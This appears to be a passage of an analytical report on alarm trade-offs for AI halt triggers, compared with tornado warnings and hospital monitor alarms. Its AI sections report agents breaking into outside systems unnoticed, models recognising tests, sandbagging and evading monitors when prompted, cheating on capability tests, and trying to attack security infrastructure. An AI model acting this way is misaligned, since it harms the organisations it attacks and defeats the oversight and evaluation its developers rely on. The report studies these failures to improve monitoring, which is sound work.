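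Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have made success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so the estimate is best treated as a rough guide.

The trial does not show that Anthropic and OpenAI raised false alarms. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group to complete the core sequence, but so few people did that the trial lost most of its statistical power. If AI had doubled the odds of completion, a trial like this would have detected it only about 36% of the time. Both companies had said only that they could not rule out a danger, and the trial could not rule it out either, because it could not exclude a doubling.

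The trial also measured AI's effect on the average novice. Most participants were undergraduates with four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to the model. The experts who examined ChatGPT agent were more worried about a resourceful, persistent novice. However, the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and simplified some tasks, so completing the sequence would not show that someone could carry out a whole project alone. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

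Participants in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, even though the models had done well on written biology tests. A trigger that relies on written tests alone therefore probably overstates how much a model would help a beginner in the lab. The newest system in the trial dates from August 2025, so it is unknown how far this holds for the models of 2026.

A larger trial would not settle the matter by itself because, as Hong and colleagues note, there is no consensus on how much help to a novice counts as meaningful. Even if everyone agreed that the true figure was 1.4, they could still disagree about whether the alarm had been false.

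### Actions that nobody noticed

The evidence on missed alarms comes from AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days after the breach, following a retrospective review of billions of runs. OpenAI emailed the agency responsible on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, and staff there first saw the message the following afternoon.

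ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts". Australia had detected nothing. Prime minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). At a parliamentary inquiry, OpenAI's chief strategy officer Jason Kwon agreed that the breach might never have become known without the company's email.

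Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about it until a week after it occurred. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said that by then the threat had been contained and the FBI alerted.

Other developers had similar incidents. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Google disclosed on 18 September that its Gemini AI had hacked into three companies in May, during a test of its hacking ability. Google disclosed this four months after the hacks, following an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*, but may have noticed them much sooner. Anthropic announced on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations, which it found by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs.

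Anthropic's review suggests a rough base rate of one dangerous run in 47,000, if each of the three break-ins came from a single run. A monitor that wrongly flagged 0.1% of the safe runs would then have raised about 141 false alarms and at most three correct ones, a false alarm ratio of 98%. The true base rate may be higher, since the review could have missed some cases and several runs may have attacked the same organisation.

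OpenAI is still finding incidents involving its agents. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company has told more than 100 organisations about them and is searching some 50 petabytes of data for more, using about 7,000 dedicated processors at more than $500,000 a day. Until such searches are complete, any figure for the share of dangerous actions that monitoring caught will probably be too high.

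An evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, shows the danger of judging a monitor by what it catches. OpenAI had told METR about incidents of cheating and concealment inside the company, and METR took their detection as a "reassuring sign" that OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies. METR published this on 26 June, a week after the Medicare breach, which OpenAI apparently had not yet noticed. METR was writing about catastrophic misalignment, such as a model systematically seeking power, and the Medicare agent did nothing of that kind. But the breach is a counterexample to METR's reasoning that monitoring which had caught some incidents would catch others.

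A developer can apply a capability threshold correctly and still fail to prevent harm. The Hugging Face attack may be an example. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical, but Sol took part in the attack, together with an unreleased model. The rating may still have been correct, because one successful attack does not show an ability to break into many hardened systems.

### Models that recognise tests

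An AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, so that a dangerous model gets the scores of a safe one. Tests for glaucoma or cracked metal do not have this weakness. Such behaviour lowers the hit rate without changing the false alarm rate, so a developer who tracks only false alarms would not notice it.

METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoned about the environment it was being tested in. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, found signs that GPT-6 Astra knew it was being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort. Such awareness makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, although it does not by itself show that a model changes its behaviour.

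OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection when testers pushed it to evade the company's monitors. It was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that many monitors read. OpenAI notes that Astra violates safety restrictions less often overall, and that these results come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. The results therefore concern ability and provide little evidence of how often Astra would do this unprompted.

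Some good test results are hard to interpret. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test that tempts a model to attack the surrounding security infrastructure when its assigned task is too hard. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra may have respected the limits, or it may have recognised the test. OpenAI added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 9 September that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. A simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks is perhaps more informative, because it resembles ordinary work and Astra did not get a perfect score. Monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol.

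METR says it could become more concerned about catastrophic misalignment if future models show far fewer bad tendencies, because the models may have learned to avoid detection. This worry is reasonable, but it makes a trigger very hard to design. If both bad results and unusually good results can indicate danger, a developer needs other evidence to decide which good results to believe.

### One model, three scores

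The people who score a test can also decide whether a trigger fires. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured in hours of a skilled person's work. METR already uses this measure when judging risk. It cited a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, as part of its case that the model was a low-risk step.

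With GPT-5.6 Sol, the measurement broke down because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. Suppose a halt trigger fired at a time horizon of 40 hours, or one working week:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval | Would a 40-hour trigger fire? |
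|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range | Yes |

There is a case for each treatment. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task, which supports METR's standard method of scoring cheating as failure. But finding and exploiting a weakness is a skill that a halt trigger ought to detect, and the standard method makes a model look less capable the more it cheats. Discarding the attempts avoids both problems, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the standard method puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, so the same runs can make Sol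 look either ordinary or far ahead of its rivals, depending on how cheating is treated.

METR does not regard any of the three figures as robust. It relied instead on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and judged that Sol was not Critical for AI self-improvement. That was sensible because other evidence suggested Sol was close to its rivals in capability. But the trend would be a poor guide to a model that had jumped ahead of it, and halt triggers are meant partly to catch such jumps.

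OpenAI faces a similar choice when a model refuses to answer. On one biology test, GPT-5.2-Thinking refused or gave a deliberately limited answer 30% of the time, so its score understated its knowledge. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts such answers as successes. This guards against missed alarms but makes false alarms more likely, since the model may not have known the answers it withheld. A developer that includes a numerical threshold in its trigger therefore needs to include the scoring rules too, before it sees the results.

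### What an ROC curve would require

To draw an ROC curve for a halt trigger, a developer would need scores from many dangerous and many safe cases, classified independently of the trigger. It would have to keep every score, including those of models and runs that it cleared. If it kept only a list of which cases passed, it would have a single point on the curve and could not tell how a higher or lower threshold would have performed.

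The main obstacle to measuring the hit rate is the small number of dangerous cases. Estimating a hit rate of around 90% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 140 independent cases. The four precautionary alarms described here came over about 15 months. At that pace, a developer would need more than 40 years to collect 140 cases, even if every alarm were real, and the models would have changed completely by then.

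Monitors that look for unauthorised actions are a more promising place to start. OpenAI's search has already found incidents affecting more than 100 organisations, and the company can replay the recorded activity through a monitor, as it did after the Hugging Face break-in. For a fair result, it would have to test the monitor on incidents that its engineers did not use to design it. It would also need people to examine a random sample of the runs that the monitor passed, to estimate how many dangerous ones it had missed. Old recordings cannot show how a newer model would behave if it knew about the monitor, so the curve would have to be updated regularly.

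Biology lacks an agreed outcome against which to check the warning signs. Researchers could repeat a trial like that of Hong and colleagues with successive generations of models, and compare each model's scores on the tests that companies use as triggers with how much it helped people in the trial. Each trial would take months of work and add only one or two data points. Before the first trial, the companies would also have to state how large an improvement in a novice's chances of success they would regard as dangerous.

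## Tornado and other weather warnings

Weather forecasters have a long record of alarms with known outcomes, which AI developers lack. The US National Weather Service has performance data on its tornado warnings going back to 1986. Researchers can use these data to compare each area's false alarm rate with how people there responded to the next warning and how many of them died.

### How forecasters issue and score tornado warnings

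Forecasters at the Weather Service's 122 local offices issue a tornado warning when radar, storm spotters or their own knowledge of how storms develop suggest that a tornado has formed or is about to. The warning covers an area along the storm's likely path for a set time, often about 30 minutes, but doesn't give a probability. Broadcasters, sirens and phone alerts pass it on, and people in the area are supposed to take shelter at once.

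The Weather Service counts a tornado warning as correct if a tornado touches down inside the warned area before the warning expires, and as a false alarm otherwise. According to Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, 74% of tornado warnings over a recent five-year period were false alarms. The ratio has usually been slightly lower since then. The official goal is 71% or less, and the Weather Service met it in 9 of the 12 fiscal years from 2011 to 2022, according to *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration’s National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by the Commerce Department's inspector general.

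The false alarm rate is much lower than the false alarm ratio, but it is hard to measure because nobody records every harmless storm that a forecaster considered and dismissed. *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) assumes that one in ten of the storms forecasters consider produces a tornado. On that assumption, a service that detects 70% of tornadoes with a false alarm ratio of 75% issues warnings for about 23% of the harmless storms. Brooks and Correia put d′, the measure of how well a test separates dangerous cases from safe ones, at roughly 1 to 1.35 for 2008 to 2011. The worked examples above mostly used a d′ of 2, so they assumed considerably better detection than tornado forecasters achieved after decades of practice.

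As with METR's time horizons, the result also depends on the scoring rules. Since late 2007, the Weather Service has split each tornado into one-minute segments and averaged the warning time across them. Bewley and colleagues cite a tornado near Dallas in December 2022 that stayed on the ground for 16 minutes. The warning came seven minutes after it touched down, yet the official lead time was 2.65 minutes instead of zero. The Weather Service kept describing lead time to the public as the time between the warning and the tornado, which made its performance look about 12% better than it was by that definition.

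### Deaths, shelter and trust

The best-known evidence for a cry-wolf effect in weather warnings comes from *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009). Simmons and Sutter used a regression to compare casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios, controlling for other factors. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed between 12% and 29% more people and injured between 14% and 32% more. The result was similar when they calculated the ratio over other areas and periods.

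These are large effects, and deaths are a more reliable measure than what people tell an interviewer. But Simmons and Sutter inferred from the pattern of casualties that people who died had ignored warnings; they did not observe this directly.

Trainor and colleagues came closer to observing the behaviour itself. After 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010, they telephoned households in the affected counties, usually within a few weeks, and asked what people had done. They compared the answers from 804 completed interviews with each county's actual false alarm ratio over about three years.

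People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to act. For each additional ten percentage points, the odds of taking any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower. If half of the people who either sheltered or did nothing in one county had sheltered, the estimate implies that about 38% would have done so in a county with a ratio ten points higher. Trainor and colleagues believed this was the first quantitative evidence of a direct link between false alarm ratios and protective behaviour, but urged significant caution in interpreting it.

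They also describe a study from the same year by Ripberger and colleagues that suggests how such an effect could arise. It linked both false alarms and missed tornadoes to lower trust in the Weather Service, and lower trust to a weaker response to future warnings. But the responses were hypothetical, so the second link depends on people correctly predicting their own behaviour.

The largest of the surveys, reported in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), covered 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States in four rounds. Neither a county's false alarm ratio nor the number of warnings it had received predicted whether people would take protective action. People were more likely to protect themselves if they thought false alarms were more common, and also if they thought the alerts were more accurate. Lim and colleagues concluded that fears of false alarms making the public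 complacent may be "overblown".

Their result is consistent with much of the earlier research on hurricanes, tornadoes and floods, which had found no cry-wolf effect either, according to Trainor and colleagues.

### Why the studies disagree

People have only a vague idea of how often warnings are false. When Trainor and colleagues asked respondents to rate how often false alarms occur, from 1 (never) to 10 (all the time), 65% chose 1 or 2, although more than half of warnings were false in most areas. A county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict its residents' ratings once the researchers accounted for other factors. Lim and colleagues also found no correlation between actual and perceived false alarm ratios, and their respondents believed warnings to be more accurate than they are.

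In the interviews by Trainor and colleagues, the actual false alarm ratio predicted behaviour, but the perceived ratio did not. This fits poorly with the usual explanation of the cry-wolf effect, in which people notice that alarms are often false and stop trusting them. Perhaps people learn from experience without being able to estimate the ratio, as someone might ignore a faulty smoke detector without knowing how often it has gone off. Or something else about those counties may explain both the false alarms and the inaction.

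Radar coverage could be one such factor in the casualty figures. Where radar covers less of the lower atmosphere, forecasters tend to issue more false alarms and also miss more tornadoes. If a regression does not fully account for this, it could attribute deaths to false alarms when the real cause was a late or missing warning. Housing and the time of day when tornadoes strike could mislead researchers similarly if they vary with the false alarm ratio.

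A more basic problem with the interviews is that every respondent in a county had the same false alarm ratio, so the study effectively compared 17 counties, not 804 independent people. The storms also ranged from two false alarms to violent tornadoes, and one tornado struck the Bronx without a warning. The model controlled for factors such as age, children, trust and family emergency plans, but not storm severity. A few unusual counties could therefore have produced much of the result. The response rate was only 11%, and 31% of respondents were over 65, compared with an average of 13% in the counties surveyed.

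The studies also measure different things, such as what people say they would do and how many are killed or injured. A person can sincerely tell an interviewer that they would take shelter, but go outside to look at the sky when a warning comes. If false alarms mainly make people slower to respond, casualty figures could reflect the delay, but a survey only about whether people would shelter may miss it.

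The public doesn't count false alarms the way the Weather Service does. Barnes and colleagues argued in *False alarms and close calls* (2007) for rating warnings on a scale of accuracy instead of as simply right or wrong. A tornado that touches down just outside the warned area makes the warning officially false, but someone who saw it pass may think the warning was a good one. Conversely, a single tornado anywhere in the warned area makes the warning officially correct, even for the many residents who saw nothing.

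Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was. About 41% described a reasonable warning of something that did not happen as predicted, such as a funnel cloud that never reached the ground. Another 35% described a warning without good cause, and some of them accused forecasters of lying. About 7% thought of equipment tests or malfunctions, and 2% said there was no such thing as a false alarm. People would probably forgive the first kind more readily than the second, though the interviews do not confirm it. After accounting for other factors, the researchers found that people's definitions did not predict whether they took protective action.

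### Alarms with no danger behind them

Some of the clearest signs of lost trust come from alarms that had no basis. Carnation, a town of about 2,000 people in Washington state, lies downstream of a large dam. In July 2020, a crew working on the warning system accidentally set off the siren, and a recorded voice announced that the dam had failed. Residents trying to flee blocked the roads. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* reports that seven more false alarms followed over the next four years. The mayor said when he drove to the evacuation site after an alarm, nobody else came. One resident who had panicked the first time said she would now wait and find out whether the danger was real.

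Carnation is a single town, and nobody measured compliance there systematically. Its residents also responded to the first alarm in large numbers, so the case fits a gradual loss of trust over repeated false alarms better than a sudden loss after one. Still, people can react differently to even one false alarm. After a mistaken alert in January 2018 warned Hawaii of an incoming ballistic missile, at least one person told researchers that he could never trust the state's emergency agency again, while others said they would be better prepared next time.

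Lim told Nautilus that how people respond to tornado warnings in a region used to them may not be a good guide to how people would respond to an unprecedented dam failure. The same caution applies to AI halts. People in Alabama have seen tornadoes, so a false alarm does not make them doubt that tornadoes exist. A company director who has never seen an AI catastrophe has more reason to question the danger itself after a needless halt, rather than put the halt down to bad luck. Directors would also probably remember every costly halt, whereas households barely notice most false tornado warnings.

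The idea of a close call might help a developer explain a halt. If it halts a run and then finds that the model had been probing the limits of its test environment, it can show the directors that evidence even if the model never escaped. If a broken monitor caused the halt, the developer has no such evidence, and the safest course is probably to admit the fault and repair it before the next alarm.

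### Experiments with false alarms and probabilities

Experiments avoid the problem of regional differences because researchers decide who receives the false alarms. In some of the earliest, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz threatened people with painful electric shocks and then cancelled the shocks. According to Nautilus, he found that each false alarm made the warnings less credible.

Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes a test that Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn of the University of Washington designed to be closer to real weather decisions. They asked 354 psychology students to play the role of a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. Spreading salt brine cost $1,000 a day in play money, and not spreading it before a freeze cost $5,000. Players who did well could win real prizes. Under the cost-loss rule, a company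 should salt the roads whenever the chance of freezing is above 20%, so even perfect advice would include many false alarms.

A computer aid advised some players on whether to salt. At the level of caution that suited those costs, 29 of its 45 recommendations to salt (64%) were false alarms. A more cautious version gave 38 false alarms in 56 recommendations (68%). Players followed the more cautious advice less often, trusted it less and earned less money. LeClerc and Joslyn called the effect moderate and said that false alarms may be a "subtle contributing factor" when people ignore weather warnings.

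The false alarm ratio rose by only four percentage points between the two versions, while the number of false alarms rose by almost a third. This fits the assumption in the worked example above, that people react to how many false alarms they have had, at least as well as it fits Roulston and Smith's, that they react to the proportion. The experiment did not separate the two explanations, and Lim and colleagues found that the number of warnings in a county made no difference to behaviour there.

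LeClerc and Joslyn also showed some players the probability of freezing. This increased compliance and improved decisions more than reducing false alarms did. It may have worked because a player who sees a 30% chance of freezing can understand why salting is sensible even though the road will probably stay clear.

This supports the suggestion above that a developer should publish its estimate of the danger when announcing a halt. But the students had advantages that a company's directors would lack. Their probabilities came from historical forecasts for two real cities, they knew exactly what each error would cost them, and they could learn from one day's result before deciding about the next. A developer's estimate of a 4% chance of catastrophe would be an expert judgement that nobody could check against a record. Directors who already distrusted the developer might distrust the estimate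 too.

A later experiment by Katharina Hembach-Stunden and colleagues, published in *Q Open* in 2023, compared false alarms with missed alarms. According to Nautilus, online participants received ten seasonal forecasts and could spend points on protection against extreme seasons. Those whose forecasts often gave false alarms spent less than those with more accurate forecasts. Those whose forecasts often missed extreme seasons spent more, whether or not the forecast contained a warning, because they had stopped trusting forecasts that predicted no extreme season.

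People who have been through a missed alarm may therefore accept more precautions for a while, including some they don't need. If AI companies behave the same way, support for halts will be highest just after an incident and weaken during a long run of needless halts. However, participants in both experiments could soon see whether each forecast had been right, which is not possible with an unverifiable halt.

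### Fewer false alarms after 2011

After tornadoes devastated parts of the South and Midwest in spring 2011, the Weather Service had a chance to test the cry-wolf theory on a national scale. On 27 April alone, 252 people died in Alabama despite prominent warnings. Almost 80% of warnings around Birmingham had been false, and James Spann, a local television meteorologist, told The Christian Science Monitor (*Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*) that he had no doubt this had killed people. After a tornado struck Joplin, Missouri, that May, the Weather Service found that many residents had become "desensitized or complacent" because of how often they thought the sirens sounded.

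Brooks and Correia infer that forecasters then began to wait for more evidence, because the warnings changed abruptly in 2012. They also found that the usual length of a warning had fallen from 45 minutes to 30. The official figures in the first three rows below come from the Christian Science Monitor, and the figures in the last two come from Brooks and Correia.

| | 2011 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that were false alarms | 73% | 70% |
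| Tornadoes detected (official measure) | 75% | 58% |
| Average lead time (official measure) | 15 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Tornadoes with a warning before touchdown | 70% | 53% |
| Tornadoes with no warning at all | 21% | 35% |

Much of the fall in the official average lead time comes from counting tornadoes without a warning as zero minutes. For tornadoes that had a warning before touchdown, the average fell less, from 18.8 minutes in 1986–2011 to 15.6 minutes in 2012–2016.

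A change in the weather does not explain these figures. Brooks and Correia found that tornadoes had similar strengths and durations before and after 2012. Warnings for severe thunderstorms, where forecasters faced no comparable pressure over false alarms, hardly changed. In ROC terms, forecasters had raised their threshold for issuing tornado warnings without becoming better or worse at telling tornadic storms from other storms. Bewley and colleagues cite the same explanation but could not establish the cause themselves. They also found that the Weather Service had not met its goals for detection or lead time since 2011.

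The three-point drop in the false alarm ratio understates how many false alarms were avoided in exchange for the 17-percentage-point drop in detection. Suppose 1,000 tornadoes occur and forecasters issue a separate warning for each one they detect. At the 2011 rates, they would detect 750 and issue about 2,030 false alarms. At the 2015 rates, they would detect 580 and issue about 1,350 false alarms. The number of false alarms falls by a third, or about four for each additional tornado missed.

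That could noticeably improve compliance if people remember how many times they have taken shelter for nothing, but they would hardly notice the share of correct warnings rising from 27% to 30%.

The two years in the table also make the trade-off between detection and false alarms look steeper than it was over a longer period. Brooks and Correia calculate that forecasters should expect to lose about two points of detection for each point they cut from the false alarm ratio, and they found that the overall change from before 2012 to after it fit this estimate. Shorter warnings also contributed to the fall in detection. A 30-minute warning is less likely to cover a tornado than a 45-minute one, and it becomes a false alarm if the tornado arrives after it expires.

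Detection fell mainly for weak tornadoes, those in the two lowest of the six grades on the scale that forecasters use. Most deadly tornadoes are stronger. Bewley and colleagues found that the Weather Service has continued to meet its lead-time goal for tornadoes in the top three grades. An emergency manager in Minnesota told The Christian Science Monitor that in most of the state the weakest tornadoes hit "cornfields and forests". The higher threshold therefore probably caused fewer deaths than one would expect from the drop in detection.

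It is less clear whether raising the warning threshold after 2011 saved lives. Simmons and Sutter had estimated that false alarms and lead times had roughly equal effects on casualties, and concluded that the Weather Service could not save lives by reducing one kind of error at the expense of the other. If they were right, the higher threshold should have made little difference overall, though Simmons later told The Christian Science Monitor that there was merit in reducing false alarms. Brooks and Correia knew of no research that had estimated the losses from each kind of error, so forecasters had raised the threshold without the figures they needed to choose it.

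The Weather Service did not collect those figures afterwards either. Bewley and colleagues found that its parent agency had no official measure of progress in reducing tornado deaths and did not assess how well its tornado warnings worked as communication. The missed tornadoes appeared in the statistics within a year, but nobody in government measured whether people had become more willing to take shelter. A developer that raises its halt threshold to preserve credibility could avoid this mistake by recording, before and after the change, how quickly and completely its staff carry out each halt order.

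## Monitor alarms in hospitals

Hospitals are a natural place to look for alarm fatigue because nurses hear alarms all day. Researchers have filmed nurses and timed how long they take to answer bedside monitors, which is a more direct measure of their responses than the Weather Service had. They have also tested ways to reduce the number of alarms.

### Why bedside monitors alarm so often

A bedside monitor tracks a patient's heart rate, breathing, blood pressure and blood oxygen. Each measurement has its own limits, and the monitor sounds an alarm or displays a message when a reading stays outside them for a few seconds. Separate software looks for abnormal heart rhythms. False alarms can be frequent overall even if each kind is rare. If ten measurements each have a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given hour, and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in that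 hour is about 40%.

According to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, manufacturers purposely set alarms to low specificity, so many sound for patients who are not in danger. This is reasonable for any single alarm limit, because a missed emergency can kill a patient while a false alarm only briefly interrupts a nurse. But the person who sets the oxygen limit does not have to consider how many heart-rate alarms the same nurse will hear.

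Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, counted every alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days, which required a special version of the monitoring network's software. The 461 patients set off 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

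Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and found that 88.8% were false. One patient with a weak electrical signal produced 45% of the alarms. If all of that patient's alarms were false, the false alarm rate for everyone else would still be about 80%. Alarms for the most serious problems were more accurate. About a third of the alarms for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping, were false, compared with 97% for one type of slow heartbeat.

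Even a true alarm may not need treatment. Drew and colleagues found 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, after excluding one patient whose implanted device corrected the rhythm each time. Only 12 of the 168 episodes lasted 30 seconds or more, and guidelines do not recommend drug treatment for shorter ones. Those 12 were life-threatening and occurred in six patients, five of whom died. Hospital researchers therefore often count "non-actionable" alarms, which include both false alarms and true ones that need no response.

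Badly chosen limits can greatly increase the number of alarms. One patient had a persistent irregular heartbeat and a heart rate that averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute, just above the hospital's limit of 130. The monitor raised more than 15,000 alarms for the irregular rhythm and another 15,000 for the heart rate, an average of 211 an hour for six days. The nurse could have prevented most of the noise by raising the limit to 150 and changing the rhythm alarm to a silent message, but did neither.

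### Deaths and slower responses

Drew and colleagues also describe a patient's death that received wide publicity in 2010. The monitor sounded several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

*Joint Commission Alert Medical Device Alarm Safety in Hospitals* (2013) states that the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, had received reports of 80 alarm-related deaths and 13 serious injuries across the United States. ECRI (2013), a patient-safety organisation, says these came from 98 events between January 2009 and June 2012, and that hospitals are known to under-report such events. A Food and Drug Administration database listed more than 560 alarm-related deaths over four years.

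These figures show that alarm failures can kill, but they do not measure alarm fatigue. The Joint Commission's *Sentinel Event Alert 50* lists other problems, such as devices that sound alike and unchanged default settings. The figures also do not show how many patients the alarms saved.

Bonafide, Lin and colleagues looked for alarm fatigue directly in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015). They put up to six cameras in each patient's room at a children's hospital, filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours and recorded 5,070 alarms. Of the alarms about a patient's condition, 87% in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward were non-actionable. They then timed how long a nurse outside the room took to enter or look in after a potentially critical alarm, and compared this with the number of non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the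 previous two hours.

| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: 90% answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: 90% answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 9.8 minutes | 25.0 minutes |
| 30–79 | 6.3 minutes | 22.5 minutes | 11.6 minutes | 44.6 minutes |
| 80 or more | 16.0 minutes | 32.0 minutes | 8.3 minutes | 63.8 minutes |

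In intensive care, the typical response became ten times slower. On the ward, the typical response hardly changed, but the slowest ones became much slower.

Bonafide and colleagues say alarm fatigue could explain the results, but there are other possible explanations. The study was too small to adjust for nurses' workload or the severity of each child's illness, and the top group in intensive care contained only 27 alarms. A nurse who came in for some other reason also counted as having responded. And since the researchers counted earlier alarms from the same patient, the nurses may have sensibly concluded that this child's monitor was unreliable, rather than become less attentive to alarms in general.

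A larger video study confirmed that ward alarms rarely need action. Only 50 of its 11,745 alarms, or about one in 235, were actionable, according to *Study: These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms* (Becker's Hospital Review). The study itself, *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (Bonafide, Localio and Holmes, 2017), found that nurses took more than ten minutes on average to respond.

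*Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (Paine, Goel and colleagues, 2016) found only two studies that had compared nurses' response times with the number of alarms they faced. One was the 2015 video study. In the other, on an adult ward, nurses took about 58 seconds to respond to the patients with the most alarms and 45 seconds for those with the fewest. That study found no link between response time and the number of false alarms, so the number of alarms may matter more than their accuracy.

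The most reassuring evidence comes from *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 396,011 alarms over two months in three Swedish emergency departments. Staff confirmed half of the most severe alarms at the monitor within 11 seconds, and half of the less severe alarms about a patient's condition within 132 seconds. An extra 250 alarms an hour would add about two seconds to the typical response to a severe alarm and about 52 seconds to the response to a less severe one.

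Staff may therefore keep up their response to the most urgent alarms by neglecting the others. However, pressing a button to confirm an alarm does not prove anyone examined the patient, and Johansson and colleagues could not tell which alarms were false. Some of the 20 staff they interviewed said frequent alarms delayed responses, while others thought their coworkers still reacted quickly to severe ones. Nearly all felt the whole team shared responsibility for alarms. One physician said this could lead people to ignore an alarm because they thought it was someone else's problem.

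### Experiments on unreliable alarms

Laboratory experiments can separate the effect of unreliable alarms from that of a heavy workload. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarm's reliability, so they answered roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The other 10% tended to answer all of the alarms or none.

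Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms is usually a poor strategy. If a quarter of alarms are true and a student answers a quarter of them at random, the student will miss three-quarters of the real problems. Under the cost-loss rule, the better strategy is to answer every alarm if missing a problem does more than four times as much harm as responding to an alarm, and to answer none otherwise.

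The students behaved much as Roulston and Smith assumed in their simplest model, which is discouraging for AI halts. The trigger in the first worked example was right about one time in 15, so people who matched their response rate to its reliability would act on only about 7% of its alarms. But none of the alarms in the experiment was nearly that unreliable, and people's responses also depend on what is at stake. In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, Bliss (1993) reports that the urgency of an alarm and the difficulty of the main task had modest but significant effects on how often students responded.

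False alarms and missed alarms can also damage trust in different ways. Joachim Meyer, who studies responses to warnings, distinguishes compliance (acting when an alarm sounds) from reliance (carrying on without extra precautions while it is silent). In theory, false alarms reduce only compliance, and missed alarms reduce only reliance.

In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students use a joystick to track a moving target while watching a gauge for failures. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but caught only eight of the 40 failures.

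After a true alarm, students whose alarm often sounded falsely took 1.69 seconds to respond, compared with 0.41 seconds for those with the perfect alarm. They were also worse at detecting failures than students with no alarm, with a d′ of 2.04 against 3.03. When the alarm was silent, they tracked the target less accurately than students with the perfect alarm, presumably because they kept checking the gauge. False alarms therefore reduced both compliance and reliance. Missed alarms reduced only reliance, and students whose alarm missed failures still responded to a true alarm in 0.37 seconds.

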